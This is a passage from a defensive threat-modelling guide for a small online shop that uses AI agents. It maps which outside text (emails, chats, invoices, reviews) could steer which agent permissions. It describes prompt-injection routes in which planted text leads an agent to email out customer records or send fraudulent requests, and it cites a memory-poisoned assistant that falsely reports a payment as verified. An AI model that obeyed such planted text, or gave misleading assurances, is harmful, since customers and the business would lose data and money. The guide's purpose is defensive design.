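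| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | Doesn't apply while the shop has only one agent |
| 8. Cascading failures | Doesn't apply while the shop has only one agent |
| 9. Human-agent trust exploitation | The owner paying a bill because the agent's entry looks right |
| 10. Rogue agents | Damage without an attacker, as at PocketOS |

*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) illustrates the ninth risk with a case close to the shop's. An AI assistant tells a finance employee that it has verified the policy requirements and that a supplier payment is safe. A poisoned memory entry has influenced the check, and the employee approves a fraudulent payment. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* reports that OWASP's general principle is "least agency", which means giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, limited tasks. The owner still has to work out which of the six permissions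 this principle rules out.

MAESTRO's seven layers run from the model at the bottom to the businesses and users around the agent at the top. The shop's vendor controls most of these layers. The full MAESTRO playbook, a community guide, has ten phases. The same community's *Quickstart* shortens the method to five steps that take half an hour and identify 10 to 15 threats, including the confused deputy and an account that can both start and approve a payment. But its users have to name the software framework and cloud services behind their agent, which the shop's owner probably can't do.

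When TS 104 223 came out in April 2025, ETSI (2025) counted 72 requirements in it. In December it became a full European Standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). For threat modelling, it lists three attacks on the model itself, which are data poisoning, model inversion (working out training data from a model's answers) and membership inference (finding out whether a particular record was in that data). A requirement much more relevant to the shop's problem is that businesses must give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, and must assess the risk of those permissions.

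ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) explains how to build a threat model for a chatbot, and a small retailer is one of its examples. The firm should list every planned connection with its permissions, ask a security specialist what harm the connections could do, and consider what would happen if the agent used them in the wrong order. The owner can do much of this without a specialist by also listing who can write the text that leads to each action.

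### The guide from Australia and New Zealand

A shop owner is more likely to read a short guide than a European standard. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence for small business* (January 2026) is about a dozen pages long and covers data leaks, unreliable or manipulated output, and weaknesses at suppliers. Much of its advice suits the example shop, including the advice to find out how a vendor reports security incidents before buying its product.

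Its main weakness is that it treats prompt injection as a way to get "sensitive, wrong or unsafe answers" from an AI system. Most of the protections it recommends for this problem suit a system that only answers. Staff check the output, and a qualified person reviews a chatbot's responses on legal, medical or financial matters. But if an agent can issue refunds, the payment provider may already have sent the money by the time an employee reads the agent's reply.

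The guide's examples have the same gap, as none involves an AI system taking an action in other software. A contractor uploaded people's health records to an AI system, a lawyer filed court papers with invented cases, and an education business was hacked because it hadn't installed an update. None of the nine items in the guide's closing checklist covers what the tool can change or send.

In fairness, the guide is about cloud services such as ChatGPT, which many small firms use only for writing and asking questions. It also recommends limiting access by role and involving a person in high-stakes operations. The Cyber Readiness Institute's *Smarter Automation, Safer Outcomes* (2026), published two months later and also for small and medium-sized businesses, starts from AI that plans tasks and uses software. An owner who prefers the Australian checklist could add a tenth item on what the tool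 can change or send and who can write the text it reads.

### Twenty-four pairs

To answer the tenth question, the owner can draw a table with the kinds of text down the side and the permissions across the top. For each box, the owner decides whether the shop has any reason to let that kind of text lead to that action. If the owner leaves staff messages aside for now, four kinds of outside text and six permissions make 24 boxes.

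| Text and who can write it | Read customer records | Read orders | Change delivery addresses | Issue refunds | Send email | Edit supplier details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email (anyone) | Sender's own | Sender's own | Sender's own | Sender's own | Replies | No reason |
| Web chat (any visitor) | Visitor's own | Visitor's own | Visitor's own | Visitor's own | Follow-ups | No reason |
| Invoice (suppliers and impostors) | No reason | No reason | No reason | No reason | No reason | New bank details |
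| Review (customers and impostors) | No reason | No reason | No reason | No reason | No reason | No reason |

The agent makes all 24 of these pairs possible, but the shop has a use for only 11. The other 13 help only an attacker. An owner might disagree about one or two pairs. For example, an angry review may deserve an apology by email, but a person can send it.

Even the useful pairs are too broad, because the agent can read every customer's record and not only the sender's.

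Some permissions are riskier together than separately. Reading a customer's record does no harm until the data leaves the shop, so the owner should check each row for dangerous combinations. Most of the 15 possible pairs of the six permissions don't matter much. The worst pair for data theft is reading customer records and sending email, and the agent has both permissions even while it is summarising product reviews.

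### The worst pairs

These are the six worst pairs, in order:

| Pair | Route | Loss | Who would notice | Can the shop undo it? | Protection chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice, supplier details | A forged invoice gives a new account number, and the owner pays into it | $12,000 after four weeks | The supplier, weeks later | The record, but seldom the payments | No agent edits supplier details |
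| Email, customer records | Planted text gets the agent to collect records and email them out | Up to 40,000 people's data | Perhaps nobody | No | Access to one verified customer's record |
| Review, customer records | The same, when the agent summarises reviews | The same | Perhaps nobody | No | No tools for the agent that reads reviews |
| Chat, refunds | A visitor lies or argues until the agent pays | $200 for one refund, or up to $60,000 in an unwatched night | Whoever checks the refunds | Rarely | A person issues refunds |
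| Email, sending email | Planted text gets the agent to ask other customers for money | Customers' money and trust | Customers who complain | No | Replies only to the customer who wrote |
| Email, delivery addresses | A stranger poses as a customer and diverts a parcel | The goods and a replacement | The real customer, days later | Yes, before dispatch | A person changes addresses |

The order depends on how much harm each attack would do and how easily an outsider could carry it out. The forged invoice comes first because it can cost thousands of dollars and the attacker doesn't need to trick the model. Stealing the customer records would do more damage, but the attacker would have to make the model follow planted instructions, which the best new models usually resist.

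Refunds are harder to rank as a threat, because one undeserved refund is easy to get and costs the shop little, while 300 in a night would be a disaster but much more difficult to get. Diverting a parcel is also easy, but the shop loses only one order each time.

The risk of fraudulent emails from the shop's own address is easy to overlook because permission to "send email" sounds harmless. A customer who receives a request for a second payment from that address has good reason to believe it, and a spam filter would not detect a forged sender because the address is real.

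The ranking matters most on the first day. The owner may need only a few minutes to remove the permission to edit supplier details, while limiting the agent to one customer's record could take weeks of emails with the vendor.

### Why invented probabilities would mislead

ETSI recommends recording the likelihood and severity of each threat, and Huang also ranks threats by likelihood and impact. A bank with years of incident records may be able to quantify both, but the shop has no such records.

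Suppose the owner estimates that a theft of all the customer records would cost $200,000, and that a refund fraud would cost $5,000 and has a 20% chance of happening in a year. The expected loss from refund fraud is then $1,000 a year. If the owner guesses a 1% yearly chance for the theft, its expected loss is $2,000 and it ranks first. If the owner guesses 0.01%, the expected loss is $20 and the theft hardly seems worth an hour's work to prevent. The public evidence doesn't rule out either figure, so the ranking would depend on the owner's guess even though it would look calculated.

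The owner is also guessing at likelihood when judging how easy an attack is, but can check the reasons for that judgement, such as whether a stranger can send the text and whether the attack has to trick the model. If an employee disagrees, the two of them can discuss a fact about the shop rather than an exact probability. Break-even calculations, like the earlier one for suppliers' bank details, are also safe to use, because they show how low the risk would have to be to break even without requiring an estimate of the actual risk.

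### Three agents instead of one

The owner can remove most of the pairs by dividing the work between three agents:

| Agent | What it reads | What it can do | What a person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Customer emails and web chat | Read one verified customer's record and orders, and reply to that customer | Refunds, address changes and unusual requests |
| Invoice | Supplier invoices | Draft entries for the accounts | Check and save each entry, change supplier details, pay |
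| Review | Product reviews | Write a summary, with no tools | Answer reviews |

Six of the 24 pairs remain. An email or a chat can lead the support agent to read a record, read orders or send a reply, always for one verified customer. The invoice agent's drafts change nothing until a person saves them.

The three agents need separate access tokens. If the vendor's product runs all three with the original token, a stranger who steers any one of them may have all the old permissions. The agents also shouldn't pass work to each other, because an instruction planted in a review could then reach an agent with access to customer data.

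Handling staff messages, the fifth kind of text, no longer requires an agent with broad permissions, because staff can make changes in the order system themselves. If an employee pastes a customer's complaint into the support agent, the complaint can't expose any more data than if the customer had emailed it.

When a customer wants a refund or a new delivery address, the support agent replies with a link to a form on the shop's website. The form goes straight to the staff, so they read the customer's own words and not a model's summary.

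ETSI suggests that if a chatbot books appointments or orders office supplies, it may be enough for a person to be able to cancel them afterwards, but that riskier actions need approval first. Refunds need approval first because the shop rarely gets the money back. Staff could correct a wrong address before dispatch, but they would have to notice it among 150 orders a day, so a person should approve address changes too.

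If the shop has six refunds a day at two minutes each and three address changes at one minute each, staff spend 15 minutes a day on them. Over 300 working days that is 75 hours, or $2,250 at $30 an hour. The support agent can still answer delivery questions, which saves up to $18,000 a year.

Salesforce's *Know the Risks When Using AI Agents* warns that attackers may flood human reviewers with requests until they approve risky ones out of fatigue. Allowing only one open request per order would make this harder. For invoices, the employee should see the original document next to the draft. The accounting software should compare the account number with the one on record, so the employee doesn't have to rely on the agent's claim to have checked it.

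If a ready-made product can't limit the support agent to one customer's records and orders, the owner should remove the agent's access to all of them. The agent could still answer questions about returns and opening hours and send customers to the order-tracking page, though it would save less time.

### Why a sender's address does not verify a customer

The support agent's limits work only if the shop knows which customer is writing. The address in an email's "From" line doesn't establish this, because the sender's software can put any address there. Mail providers can check whether a domain's owner has authorised the server that sent the message, but some owners set no rules for this check, or don't ask providers to reject messages that fail it. An email can also display a customer's name while using a different address.

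A forged email can also redirect the reply. Suppose a stranger emails as a customer called Anna, asks where her order is, and sets their own address for replies. An agent that looks up Anna's record from the "From" line and then replies to the email would send her order details to the stranger.

Sending replies only to the address on Anna's record would prevent that leak. It wouldn't stop the stranger from diverting her parcel if the agent could change delivery addresses, because the stranger doesn't need to see the reply. And if someone has taken over Anna's mailbox, their emails come from her address and pass every check on the server.

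An order number and postcode are weak proof of identity too, since both may be on the parcel's label. Typing Anna's email address into the web chat is no proof that the visitor is Anna.

The customer therefore has to log in before the agent can open a record.

### Routes that pairing misses

None of the 24 pairs covers the theft of the support agent's token. How much the redesign helps against such a theft depends on what enforces the limit to one customer. If only the vendor's software enforces it, a stolen token may still open all 40,000 records. If the order system issues a short-lived token for each customer who logs in, a stolen token opens one record. The most important question for the owner to ask the vendor about the new design is which of these it uses.

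Pairing doesn't cover altered connectors either. If the support agent sends 60 replies a day, a connector that secretly copies them for 30 days could leak 1,800 replies. That would be a serious breach, but much smaller than the theft of all customer records. The main protections are to use few connectors and to check the record of sent messages.

Staff can also undo the design by mistake. An employee might connect a new AI assistant to the shop system with the shared administrator password, which would bring back many of the pairs the owner has removed. Giving each employee a separate account, without the right to connect new software, would prevent that. An employee might also save a supplier's new bank details without phoning the supplier, so the owner should require the call even for urgent requests that seem to come from the owner.

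The six STRIDE categories are a quick way to look for other gaps. Denial of service needs none of the agent's permissions, so pairing can't reveal it. Some vendors charge for each conversation, so the owner should set a spending limit in case somebody sends the shop 5,000 emails overnight. Repudiation is a problem while several people share a login, because an employee could deny having issued a refund.

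### The remaining risk

An attacker who completely controlled the support agent could still get it to promise an 80% discount in writing. Ordinary software could add a fixed line to every reply stating that the agent can't agree to discounts or refunds. This would make it harder for a customer to claim they believed the promise, though it might not settle a dispute.

Someone who steals a customer's password could read that customer's orders through the agent, as they already could on the website. A forged invoice could still fool the person who checks the drafts. Text planted in a review could make the summary leave out complaints about a dangerous lamp, so somebody should read the one-star reviews directly.

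The most serious remaining risk is probably a break-in at the vendor, especially if the support agent's token opens every record. If it does, the owner should treat the redesign as unfinished. Otherwise, the shop keeps most of the savings from the agent, and a stranger can't use a single message to steal all the customer records or redirect a supplier's payments unless a person makes a mistake. ETSI acknowledges that AI systems will still carry a higher level of risk despite these controls. The owner should write down which risks the shop accepts and why, because a later change may make one of them unacceptable.

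### When to reopen the model

ETSI requires firms to repeat their threat modelling whenever they add or change a setting that creates security risks. The table of pairs makes this quick, because a new permission for the support agent adds only two pairs, one for email and one for chat, and a new kind of text adds three.

A customer's photo of a broken lamp can contain writing, and the model may read it. ETSI advises firms whose model can process images to consider attacks through them, even if the firm uses the model only for text.

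The owner should go through the table again when:

- someone adds a connector, a tool or a permission;
- an agent starts to read a new kind of text, such as photos or social media messages;
- the vendor switches on a memory or lets the agents pass work to each other;
- the vendor changes the model or the company that runs it;
- the shop raises a limit or stops requiring a person's approval;
- a supplier reports a break-in;
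- a log shows an action that nobody can explain;
- an employee with administrator rights leaves.

Vendors can add features and change default settings without the owner noticing. So every three months, the owner should compare each agent's current permissions with the table, and log in with a test account to check that the support agent still can't open another customer's order.
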